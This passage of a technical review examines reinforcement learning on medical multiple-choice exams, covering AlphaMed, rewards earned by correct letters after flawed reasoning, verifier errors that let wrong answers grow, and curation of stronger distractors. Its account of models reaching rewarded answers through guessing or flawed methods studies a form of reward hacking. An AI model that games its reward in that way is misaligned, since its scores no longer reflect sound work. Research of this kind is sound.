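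Calling MedXpertQA "out-of-distribution" is generous, because some of its questions come from the same American licensing exam as MedQA. Zuo and colleagues did use AI models to reword them and physicians to check them. The questions from specialist board exams are further from the training data, so a separate score on those would be a better test of how far the gains generalise.

Some of AlphaMed's 17.5-point gain on MedQA may also come from better answer formatting. In *Medmarks*, a large comparison of models on medical tasks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models were especially likely to ignore formatting instructions, which caused simple graders to mark correct answers as wrong. They wrote a more tolerant grader to avoid this.

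Liu and colleagues report that, on release, the 8-billion-parameter version of AlphaMed outperformed the much larger QwQ-32B, and the 70-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-4o. These comparisons are now dated, and GPT-4o wasn't the strongest competitor even then. Zuo and colleagues had already cited a score of 96% on MedQA for OpenAI's o1-preview. A year later, the leading models in *Medmarks* included Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The average across all the models that Warner and colleagues tested was 78.4% on MedQA and about 23.6% on MedXpertQA, slightly above the smaller AlphaMed on both. The comparison between the same Llama model before and after training remains more useful because it doesn't depend on competing models.

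All of AlphaMed's tests are closed-ended. The model chooses among lettered options or, for PubMedQA, among yes, no and maybe, so the scores don't show whether it could name a diagnosis without a list. Even on these exams, scores depend partly on how well a model handles the list. Warner and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed scores, usually more for smaller models. Adding a fifth option to a four-option test could also lower accuracy considerably, again more for smaller models.

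### Reasoning before the letter

In its printed answers, AlphaMed works through the case before choosing an option, unlike Med-RLVR, which tends to give its answer first. In one example, AlphaMed does a clinical calculation step by step, relates the result to a measure of the patient's risk, and chooses the matching option.

Both experiments rewarded the model for choosing the right letter on a medical exam, so neither the reward nor the type of question can explain this contrast on its own. The most obvious difference is the starting model. Llama 3.1 Instruct was larger and had already learned to give structured answers, so it had better reasoning for the reward to reinforce. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that model size or earlier SFT might matter. The prompt may also have helped, since AlphaMed had to put its letter in a box at the end, but a model could still announce its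 choice in the first sentence and box it later.

The two experiments also differed in their training algorithms, their penalties for bad layout and their mix of questions, and no one has changed these one at a time. Running AlphaMed's method on the 3-billion-parameter base model would help separate their effects. The available evidence suggests that rewarding the correct answer letter can preserve step-by-step reasoning in a model that already has it. The evidence that the reward created that reasoning is much weaker.

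## Correct letters reached by wrong reasoning

*ContextRL* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, gives an example from physics. A picture shows two magnets with their south poles facing each other, so they repel. The model mistook one pole for a north pole, concluded that the magnets attract, and still chose the correct option, B. A reward that depends only on the letter reinforces this response as strongly as a response that reads the poles correctly.

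The long-run effect of such rewards depends on why the flawed reasoning led to the right letter. If it was luck, the reward mostly adds noise to training. A flawed method that regularly beats guessing is a bigger problem, because training can reinforce it. Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they model the chance of a correct answer after wrong reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and systematic preference.

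### Luck teaches the letter but not the reasoning

Take the pregnancy question again, with its six options and the answer E. Suppose the model sometimes reasons well about the infection and sometimes misreads the case, but always picks its letter blindly. It then chooses E one time in six, whatever it wrote before. In a large group of rollouts, GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of about +2.24 and each wrong one about −0.45. The average advantage of a rollout with good reasoning is therefore

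$$\tfrac{1}{6}(2.24) + \tfrac{5}{6}(-0.45) \approx 0$$

and the average for a rollout that misreads the case is the same. Over many groups, training favours neither kind of reasoning. Within a single group it may well favour one, for instance if all the lucky rollouts happened to misread the case. These pushes cancel only on average, so a training run of limited length leaves some random drift in how the model reasons.

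Training always pushes the letter towards E, so the updates add up rather than cancel, and the model gradually memorises the answer. A random reward wouldn't push consistently towards E. Memorisation is a greater risk for Med-RLVR, which trained on each question ten times, than for AlphaMed, which trained on each about once.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the general formula. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning, and $c$ the share of rollouts with correct reasoning. For large groups, the average advantages are

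$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{incorrect reasoning: } \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the letter is independent of the reasoning, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and both averages are zero. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often, training favours it. Wen and colleagues assume that it does, and they support this with a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. After training, the model was more likely to produce at least one response with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, for every number of attempts they tried up to 1,024. Multiple-choice questions weaken this effect because guessing raises $\beta$, to about 17% with six options and 50% with two.

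Lucky guesses alone should slow learning without reversing it. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for checkers that make random mistakes. In their analysis, accuracy rises as long as the checker accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to program, and its accuracy began to fall at about the predicted point.

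### When a flawed method beats guessing

The formula treats all incorrect reasoning alike, but some flawed methods work better than others. In the pregnancy question, a model that rules out two options and then guesses is right 25% of the time, compared with 17% for a blind guess. Suppose sound reasoning is right 90% of the time, and the remaining rollouts are split equally between elimination and blind guessing. The average advantages in a large group are then:

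| Share of rollouts with sound reasoning | Sound reasoning | Elimination, then a guess | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5% | +1.53 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| 20% | +1.16 | −0.20 | −0.38 |

Training reinforces elimination when it scores above the model's average on the same question. In this example, that holds until sound reasoning appears in about 6% of rollouts. If the model could narrow the choice to two options, the threshold would be about 29%. So training is most likely to reinforce elimination on questions the model can rarely solve properly.

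In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved a similar condition for single steps of reasoning. They divide the chance of reward when the model takes a step by the chance when it doesn't. Training favours the step if this ratio is above 1, discourages it if the ratio is below 1, and has no average effect if it equals 1. Their proof uses a simplified model that learns only from rewarded responses. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) derives an average update for GRPO that points approximately towards higher expected reward. GRPO should therefore also favour steps that raise the chance of success, whether or not they are sound.

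Barzilai and colleagues also show how a model can get stuck with a flawed method. In their constructed problem, the prompt is the digit 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward. Writing 2 twice earns it only if the prompt was 1, and mixed pairs never do. Suppose the model starts out writing 1 20% of the time. If its first digit is 1, it earns the reward 20% of the time, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it earns the reward 40% of the time. Training therefore pushes it towards 2, and it ends up correct on only half the prompts. A model that starts out writing 1 more than a third of the time learns the perfect solution.

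*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes this problem in a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions. The paper reports that complex medical questions often had simple, guessable answers, which the model could learn to give without mastering the clinical logic.

Flawed reasoning may help a model learn to reason soundly. *FAPO* (2025) calls flawed but rewarded responses "stepping stones", because they are most common on questions that a model is only beginning to get right. During training, however, their proportion stayed at around 30% while accuracy rose, and the paper argues that fully rewarding them at that stage holds the model back.

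### Estimating whether a model can solve a question

Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, looked for a way to give lucky answers less weight. They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it is higher than the rate expected from random guessing. They estimate the true rate from a sample of responses, initially treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ correct answers in $G$ attempts, the estimate becomes a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+G-k$. The share of this distribution above the guessing rate is the probability that the question is solvable.

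Random guessing on a five-option question would average 6.4 correct answers in 32 attempts. This formula gives a question with 3 correct answers an 8% chance of being solvable, one with 6 a 50% chance, and one with 10 a 95% chance. Smaller samples separate questions less clearly. With four options, a question with 1 correct answer in 8 attempts has a 30% chance of being solvable, while one with 4 in 32, the same success rate, has only a 6% chance.

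Schumann and Riezler gave GPT-4.1 the question, the correct answer and the model's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. They compared its verdicts with human labels for 200 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 rejected all 91 solutions that people marked wrong and 6 of the 109 they marked right. In one of those six, a runner became 10% faster and his new time was calculated as 10% less than 40 seconds, or 36 seconds. The correct time is 36.4 seconds, so rejecting the solution was reasonable.

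For a second check, Schumann and Riezler changed a number at random in 200 reference solutions from AQuA, a collection of mathematics word problems with five options. GPT-4.1 missed the change in only five. It also rejected 41 of the unaltered solutions, and when Schumann and Riezler read these, they found an error in every one. Both checks used mathematics, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 judges the reasoning about photographs later in the study.

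When Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters answered an AQuA question correctly, its reasoning was sound only 47% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the 8-billion-parameter version. A question's estimated solvability closely tracked whether any of 32 responses contained sound reasoning. A model that can't work out the answer still picks the right letter sometimes, but its reasoning in those cases is nearly always wrong.

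### The questions that teach most

Schumann and Riezler next measured how much a model learns from correct responses to questions of different difficulty. They sampled 32 responses per question from Llama 2 7B and grouped the questions by how many of the responses were correct. They then took 2,000 questions from each group, with one correct response per question, and fine-tuned the model on them. They ran this experiment five times each on AQuA, the medical collection MedMCQA, and a set of questions about social situations.

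In all three subjects, accuracy on new questions improved most after training on questions of intermediate difficulty. The benefit rose steeply as questions went from almost never solved to sometimes solved, then declined gradually as they became easy. Schumann and Riezler explain this by multiplying the share of wrong answers, which indicates how much is left to learn, by the probability that the question is solvable. This experiment used SFT, so it shows how useful the responses are as examples to copy and doesn't directly measure what reinforcement learning would gain from them.

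GRPO weights these responses quite differently. With 32 rollouts, a lone correct one has an advantage of +5.57, the largest possible, although it is also the most likely to be a lucky guess. Schumann and Riezler started from Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They then multiplied each advantage by the probability that the question is solvable. For a correct rollout on a five-option question, their formulas give:

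| Correct rollouts out of 32 | Probability that the question is solvable | Dr. GRPO advantage | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 16 | over 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 | over 99% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

They also used solvability to train a separate network that scores responses. Among responses with the right answer, this network picked one with sound reasoning 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points more often than a network trained on correctness alone. Length was a poor guide to sound reasoning. The longest correct response from the 1-billion-parameter model had sound reasoning on 26% of AQuA questions, compared with 47% for one picked at random.

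### What the adjustment changed

In the main reinforcement learning experiment, Schumann and Riezler trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 on AQuA three times with each method. They tested the trained models on AQuA and on multiple-choice versions of two other mathematics datasets, MATH and GSM8K. "Sound" in the table is the percentage of correct answers with sound reasoning.

| | AQuA: accuracy | AQuA: sound | MATH: accuracy | MATH: sound | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: sound |
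|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 47.0 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 55.6 | 66.0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.9 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 46.3 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| With the adjustment | 59.5 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 78.2 | 73.5 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The adjustment added less than 1 point to accuracy on each test and between 1.3 and 3.7 points to the soundness of the reasoning. Both effects were statistically significant when Schumann and Riezler pooled the three tests.

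On MATH, Dr. GRPO raised accuracy by 17.4 points but hardly changed the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the proportion of responses with both a correct answer and sound reasoning. That estimate rose by about 8 points, so about half of the additional correct answers had flawed reasoning. On AQuA, the source of the training questions, nearly all of the additional correct answers had sound reasoning.

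Schumann and Riezler repeated the comparison with Aya, an 8-billion-parameter model that had to choose the place or year in which a photograph was taken. The adjustment improved reasoning by about 5 points and accuracy by about half a point on the task used for training. In one example, the model trained without the adjustment correctly placed a railway station in Amsterdam, but GPT-4.1 marked its reasoning as incorrect. That reasoning relied partly on a sign that supposedly named a local landmark, "Munsters".

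The adjustment made the model's answers less varied and made it less likely to find the correct answer at least once in four attempts. It also corrects only for luck. A model that rules out two of five options and guesses among the rest will average 10.7 correct answers in 32 rollouts. The formula would almost certainly classify the question as solvable and give these rollouts close to the largest adjusted advantage.

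### When accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, September 2026) analyses what happens when a checker consistently accepts some wrong responses. It divides responses into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. In an exam, these could be sound reasoning with the right letter, flawed reasoning with the right letter, and any response with the wrong letter. The analysis assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response and that training follows the exact direction of increasing reward, without sampling noise.

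The reward depends on the total share of accepted responses, so it can rise while correctness falls. If 60% of responses are accepted and 30% of those are errors, 42% of all responses are correct. If acceptance later reaches 80% but half of the accepted responses are errors, only 40% are correct. Moya and colleagues proved that errors gain a larger share of accepted responses exactly when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0$$

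Here $q$ is the current share of errors among accepted responses. Each $\bar s$ is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of accepted errors ($H$), correct responses ($G$) or rejected responses ($N$). The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can raise or lower the share of errors. It is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses.

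In their simplest example, the model has one possible response of each kind, each with its own adjustable score. Errors then grow relative to correct responses exactly when they are already more likely. If the model starts with a 20% chance of the correct response and a 30% chance of the error, both become more common at first, but the error grows faster. The outcome depends on the model's tendencies before training, as in the digit problem of Barzilai and colleagues.

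Moya and colleagues also proved that, in general, the training record alone isn't enough to determine whether accepted errors exist. Two exams with the same answer key would produce identical records even if the accepted reasoning were sound in one and flawed in the other. To guarantee detection, researchers need further information, such as a separate check of the reasoning or a justified assumption about the task.

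The experiments all use constructed data, not real exam questions. In simulations with artificial responses, correctness rose throughout when errors initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. Changing only the features of the rejected responses removed the decline at 30%, so these percentages aren't general thresholds.

In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to turn six digits into twelve by following a table of rules. The checker looked at only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. Before the reinforcement learning, they had also trained the model on examples that copied the hint, so it already gave accepted but wrong responses more often than correct ones (39.1% against 30.5%). After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of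 responses, up from 69.5%, but the share that were correct had fallen to 2.2%. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses for correctness and used the results to adjust training, that share reached 95.2%.

Errors that arise naturally may grow less during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong. The study detected no growth in such errors during training, but it does not rule it out. Schumann and Riezler's multiple-choice results are also more encouraging than the digit experiment. Even without their adjustment, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell on every test, although on MATH it fell by less than 1 point.

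## The number and quality of wrong options

Schumann and Riezler give lucky answers less weight after a model has produced them. Guo and colleagues instead change the questions so that flawed reasoning leads to the right letter less often. They varied the number of wrong options per question and, in separate experiments, how tempting those options were.

### How flawed reasoning reaches the right letter

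Guo and colleagues write the chance of a correct answer after flawed reasoning as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight of blind guessing, between 0 and 1. The remaining weight, $1-\lambda$, is for responses in which the model's reasoning is flawed but it still prefers one option, and $s$ is the chance that it prefers the correct one. Weak distractors make $s$ high because the model can reject them for almost any reason. Strong distractors match mistakes the model is likely to make, so they draw it away from the correct option.

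Suppose that half of the flawed responses end in a blind guess, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. With four options and an $s$ of 0.4, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 32.5%. Other combinations give these values:

| Options | Weak distractors ($s$ = 0.4) | Strong distractors ($s$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 30% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 25% | 10% |

In this example, a two-option question with a strong distractor rewards flawed reasoning slightly less often than a four-option question with weak ones. Adding options reduces only the guessing term, but in practice it probably lowers $s$ too, because flawed reasoning then has more wrong answers it can reach. This makes the two effects hard to separate in an experiment.

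### Two options or ten

To test the effect of $n$, Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made versions with two, four, six and eight options by keeping the correct answer and drawing distractors at random. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested every trained model on all five, including the original. They did the same with Qwen2-7B, choosing it over the newer Qwen2.5 because they suspected Qwen2.5 had already been trained on some test questions. Both starting models were instruction-tuned. Training used a variant of GRPO that compares each of eight rollouts with the average of the other seven.

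The Llama models scored as follows (accuracy in %):

| Options in training | 2-option test | 4-option test | 6-option test | 8-option test | 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 67.82 | 60.50 | 54.28 | 52.44 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 69.96 | 63.79 | 57.40 | 56.19 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 69.58 | 64.07 | 59.21 | 57.87 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 69.65 | 63.93 | 60.92 | 58.17 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 69.79 | 63.32 | 60.19 | 58.61 |

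On every test, the model trained with the same number of options scored best. If the number of training options made no difference, the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 120. But many of the differences are tiny. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and on the four-option test the models trained on four, six, eight and ten options are within 0.4 points of each other. The clear losses came from large mismatches. Training on two options instead of ten lowered the score on the ten-option test by 6.2 points, and training on ten instead of two lowered the score on the two-option test by 3.3 points.

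Qwen fits the pattern less well:

| Options in training | 2-option test | 4-option test | 6-option test | 8-option test | 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.61 | 64.19 | 56.34 | 49.50 | 46.66 |
| 4 | 72.15 | 65.15 | 58.22 | 51.92 | 48.57 |
| 6 | 71.17 | 64.36 | 57.49 | 52.71 | 49.68 |
| 8 | 67.68 | 61.59 | 56.34 | 52.13 | 48.37 |
| 10 | 68.68 | 63.67 | 57.82 | 53.50 | 50.07 |

The model trained on four options did best on the six-option test, and the one trained on ten did best on the eight-option test. The model trained on eight options did worse than the one trained on ten on every test, including the eight-option one. That looks more like an unlucky training run than an effect of using eight options. Matching the number of training options to the test still helped Qwen a lot on the two-option test, where the model trained on two options beat all the others by at least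 5.5 points.

Guo and colleagues think the model overfits to the number of choices it sees in training. Part of this overfitting may be a learned preference for certain letters. They moved the correct answers in the ten-option test so that each letter from A to J was right equally often, then counted the letters the models chose. Models trained on two options chose A and B too often, models trained on ten spread their answers almost evenly, and the untrained models were in between. The preference for A and B is unsurprising because two-option training never rewards a later letter. Labelling the two options with random letters from A to J during training would show how much of the overfitting comes from the letters alone.

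Training the larger Qwen2.5-14B on two-option questions raised its score from 81.88% to 86.13% on the two-option test, but only from 62.63% to 62.92% on the ten-option test. Training on ten options raised the ten-option score to 67.94%. The subject matter was the same throughout, so most of the gain from two-option training applied only to questions with few options. MedXpertQA and the MMLU-Pro health questions have up to ten options each, so for a model trained on four, they also test how well it handles longer lists, not just medical reasoning.

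If the format of the test is unknown, training on a mixture of option counts is a reasonable compromise. A Llama model trained on an equal mixture averaged 66.02% over the five tests, compared with 66.06% for the best single option count. For Qwen, the mixture averaged 58.76% and the best single count 59.20%.

### Adding options back

A developer with short lists of options can also have a language model lengthen them. Guo and colleagues cut the ten-option questions down to two or four, then had Llama write enough new distractors to bring them back to ten. This raised Llama's score on the ten-option test from 52.44% to 56.12% for the questions cut to two options, and from 56.19% to 56.72% for those cut to four. Having the much larger GPT-OSS-120B write the distractors instead changed the results by less than 0.3 points, so Llama was probably not learning new facts from a stronger model's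 distractors.

Qwen did as well with the refilled lists as with the original ten options, but Llama remained about 2 points behind. Guo and colleagues take Llama's shortfall as a sign that the quality of distractors matters. They describe the original lists as human-written, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote at least six of the nine distractors in each list before Wang and colleagues had experts review them. The comparison is therefore mostly between two sets of machine-written distractors, one of which experts had reviewed.

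### Measuring the pull of a distractor

Teachers have long known that many distractors don't help to test students. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) examined 514 questions from nursing exams in Hong Kong. They counted a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of students chose it, or if strong students chose it more often than weak ones. By that standard, 12.3% of the questions had no functioning distractors and another 34.8% had only one.

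Guo and colleagues use a similar measure, with repeated answers from one model in place of a class of students. They sample eight responses to a question and calculate the strength of distractor $j$ as

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{responses that choose distractor } j}{\text{all wrong responses}}$$

If a model answers correctly three times, chooses B four times and chooses D once, B has a strength of 4/5 = 0.8 and D has a strength of 1/5 = 0.2. Every other distractor has a strength of 0. If the model makes no mistakes, all distractors have a strength of 0.

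This measure ranks the distractors within a question but doesn't show how often the model chooses them. A distractor that the model chooses once in eight attempts has a strength of 1 if it makes no other errors, the same as one it chooses every time.

For a direct test, Guo and colleagues reduced each MMLU-Pro question to the correct answer and one distractor, which was the weakest, the strongest or a random one. They then trained on these two-option questions and tested on ten options:

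| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest, judged by the model's own answers | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest, judged by the model's own answers | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Strongest, judged by the other model in the table | 52.25% | 46.94% |
| Strongest, judged by DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |

Qwen's score differs by 7.1 points between the weakest and the strongest distractor, and Llama's differs by 3.9. All of these runs use the same number of options, so blind guessing can't explain the differences.

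However, almost all of the difference is between the weakest distractor and a random one. Using the strongest distractor instead of a random one added only 0.8 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen, which could easily be chance. The claim that a model learns best from distractors that fool it in particular also rests on small differences, as small as 0.04 points for Qwen.

It is odd that random distractors and the strongest distractors performed almost equally well. A model that is right half the time makes four errors in eight attempts, so at most four of the nine distractors can have a strength above 0. A random choice would then pick a distractor with a strength of 0 more than half the time. Perhaps a moderate share of tempting distractors is enough to keep the model reasoning. Runs that mixed weak and strong distractors in different proportions could test this.

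### Easy choices and short answers

When the model trained with the weakest distractors, the share of questions it answered correctly in every rollout rose rapidly. The share stayed consistently lower with the strongest distractor or with all ten options. When the share is high, fewer questions produce an update, as happened with PubMedQA in the AlphaMed experiments.

Responses also became shorter with weak distractors, for both Llama and Qwen, whereas the other two settings encouraged longer ones. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model skipping detailed reasoning. The two-option runs differed only in their distractors, so this is good evidence that the quality of wrong options can affect how much a model writes. If one option is absurd, the model can earn the reward without detailed reasoning. Weak distractors may also explain Med-RLVR's early answers on its easier questions, although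 Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how strong their distractors were.

Image recognition provides separate evidence that distractors matter. Kumar, Sadhu and Nevatia (2025), in *DiVE-k*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to identify bird species from photographs. For each training picture, they had the untrained model name the bird 20 times and turned its most frequent answers into a list of up to five options. They added the correct species if it was missing and dropped pictures on which the model gave only the correct answer. They then trained with GRPO on these lists and compared the result with training on other kinds of options:

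| Options in training | Species used in training | New species |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5% | 58.7% |
| Random species | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Species with similar names or descriptions, found by a text-embedding model | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| The model's own frequent answers | 80.5% | 65.5% |

Random options improved accuracy on the training species but slightly reduced it on new ones. Using the model's own answers as options raised accuracy on new species by 6.8 points. The difference between tempting and random options is far larger here than in the MMLU-Pro experiment, probably because a random bird is often easy to rule out, while even a randomly chosen MMLU-Pro distractor was written to be plausible.

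Training on lists of the model's own answers had the added advantage of resembling the test, in which the model proposed a list of candidates and then chose from it. Kumar and colleagues' result supports training with wrong options that the model is likely to confuse with the right answer, but some of the 6.8 points may come from this similarity.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues used their findings to design Iterative Distractor Curation, a procedure that keeps the stem and the correct answer and searches for stronger distractors. One model, by default Qwen2.5-32B, writes candidates. The model to be trained then answers the question, and its wrong answers determine which candidates stay.

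They illustrate the procedure with a question about a 58-year-old man treated for a blocked heart artery after a heart attack. Five days later he is dizzy and has low blood pressure, and a catheter detects a rise in oxygen in the artery leading to his lungs. The task is to say what else a doctor would expect to find. The oxygen reading suggests that the wall between the two lower chambers of the heart has ruptured, letting oxygen-rich blood leak across from the left side. The correct answer is a harsh murmur at the lower left edge of the breastbone. According to I.M. Matters (2018), a publication of the American College of Physicians, such a rupture may produce this murmur and typically occurs three to five days after a major heart attack.

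The model chose it every time, so none of the original distractors had any strength. The procedure then went through two phases.

In the filling phase, Qwen2.5-32B wrote three new distractors, each describing a different murmur. Two were kept because they led the model to answer wrongly. The third, a continuous "machinery-like" murmur, was dropped because the model didn't choose it in any of the samples. A later round replaced it with a low-pitched rumbling murmur.

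The replacement phase began once there were three working distractors. In each round, the writer proposed one candidate to replace the weakest distractor, and the program swapped it in only if it was stronger. The two successful candidates were a click followed by a late murmur, and a soft, blowing murmur at the tip of the heart. The soft murmur is a good distractor medically because it would fit a leaking mitral valve, another complication of heart attacks, so a student has to use the oxygen reading to reject it.

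After seven rounds, the program compares all the versions it has recorded. It takes the one with the most working distractors and, if several tie, the one the model answers correctly least often. Original distractors fill any places still empty. (The example doesn't show how much the question improved, because Guo and colleagues print the same four options for its original and final versions.)

To save time, the model answers with only a letter during these strength checks, without reasoning. The procedure therefore selects wrong options that the model tends to choose when it doesn't reason. If a few lines of reasoning would rule out many of these options, training on them would reward the model for reasoning before it answers, which may be part of why the method helps. The seven rounds take about an hour and a half for roughly 10,000 questions on eight H200 processors, compared with 18 to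 20 hours for training.

The repeated testing seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite all three distractors at once, without measuring their strength, Qwen2-7B improved less on new medical tests than it did with the iterative method.

### When a wrong option is right

A search for wrong options that a model often chooses may turn up options that are also correct. Guo and colleagues therefore have a language model compare each new distractor with the official answer, and they replace any it judges equivalent. In a check of 5,000 MedQA questions, the model flagged 652 candidates across 222 questions. Typically, the candidate and the official answer were two names for the same thing, such as vitamin B1 and thiamine, or giant cell arteritis and temporal arteritis.

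This check catches synonyms but may miss a different answer that is also right, because its instructions allow a match only if the two texts mean the same thing. In the earlier question about a urinary infection in pregnancy, the official answer is nitrofurantoin, but doctors also use cephalexin. Since the two drugs are not equivalent, cephalexin could pass the check as a distractor. A model that knew cephalexin was a reasonable treatment would sometimes choose it, which would give it a high strength. That would help keep it on the list, and training would then penalise sound medical reasoning.

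Experience with expanded exams suggests this risk is real. When Wang and colleagues reviewed MMLU-Pro, they recorded 2,266 cases in which an option marked wrong was actually correct. For *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) added five options to each of 12,000 Turkish exam questions, borrowing them from other questions in the same subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions in both forms, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It fell 24.4 points on questions flagged as asking for an exception, such as which statement is not true, and 5.9 points on the others. A borrowed statement can easily be a second correct answer when the question asks for something that doesn't fit.

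Bayram also had people check 200 of the expanded questions. In one set of records, 47 are marked as having more than one right answer; in another, 31 are, though 25 of those remained unresolved. The true rate is uncertain, and it may be lower for Iterative Distractor Curation. Bayram forced a language model to pick five borrowed options even if none was suitable, whereas Guo and colleagues write new options for each question and can reject them. But they also select the options that draw the most answers, which tends to raise the rate. Having doctors review a few hundred curated questions would be a cheap way to find out how many have more than one right answer.

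### Fewer spurious rewards

Guo and colleagues measured how often responses reached the correct letter through flawed reasoning, to see whether better options made the reward more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the answer and reasoning in each response, and people then checked its judgments. Increasing the number of options on MMLU-Pro from two to ten cut the rate of these spurious rewards from 0.241 to 0.095. On MedQA, where the number of options stayed at four, curating the options cut the rate from 0.260 to 0.110.

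The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the first fall came from guessing. Suppose that $\lambda$, $s$ and the rate of flawed reasoning are the same with two options as with ten. A blind guess succeeds 50% of the time with two options and 10% with ten, so a fall of 14.6 points would mean that blind guesses after flawed reasoning made up 14.6/0.4, or about 36.5%, of all responses. These guesses would produce about 18 of the 24 points of spurious rewards with two options. With ten, they would produce fewer than 4 of the 9.5 points, and the rest would come from the model's preference for the correct option despite flawed reasoning. The assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, but the estimate shows why adding more options would soon stop helping.

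The fall in the spurious-reward rate on MedQA may overstate the improvement, because curation also makes questions harder, and spurious rewards become rarer when the model gives fewer correct answers of any kind. For example, if accuracy fell from 60% to 40% while the spurious-reward rate fell from 0.260 to 0.110, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning would fall from 43% to 28%. That would still be a useful reduction, but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

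### How much curation added

For the main comparison, Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA and averaged each model's accuracy over five medical tests: MedQA, MedXpertQA, PubMedQA, and the medical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.63% | 39.39% |
| Original questions | 49.45% | 40.89% |
| Options removed | 50.46% | 40.83% |
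| Options removed, unsuitable questions left out | 50.91% | 40.89% |
| Questions rewritten by a language model to need no options | 50.49% | 40.36% |
| Curated distractors | 51.90% | 42.62% |

The main gains Guo and colleagues report, 3.27 points for Llama and 3.23 for Qwen, are measured against the untrained models. Compared with reinforcement learning on the original questions, curation added 2.45 points for Llama and 1.73 for Qwen. Llama improved most on MedQA, where it scored 62.14% after training on the original questions and 66.14% with curation. On MedXpertQA, the hardest test, its score rose from 16.29% to 19.31%.

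Models may be able to learn more from the original questions than this baseline suggests. Training on them raised Llama's MedQA score by only 3.1 points, whereas Liu and colleagues raised the same model's score by as much as 15.5 points using only 1,200 questions. The two groups trained and graded their models differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference between the two gains is several times larger than the benefit of curation, and it is unclear how much improved distractors would add to a training setup as effective as AlphaMed's.

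Removing the options altogether came closer to matching curation. For Llama, all three removal methods beat training on the original multiple-choice questions, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For Qwen, they made no difference or did slightly worse. Curation did better on average than any of the three, so the case for keeping the options depends on improving them first.

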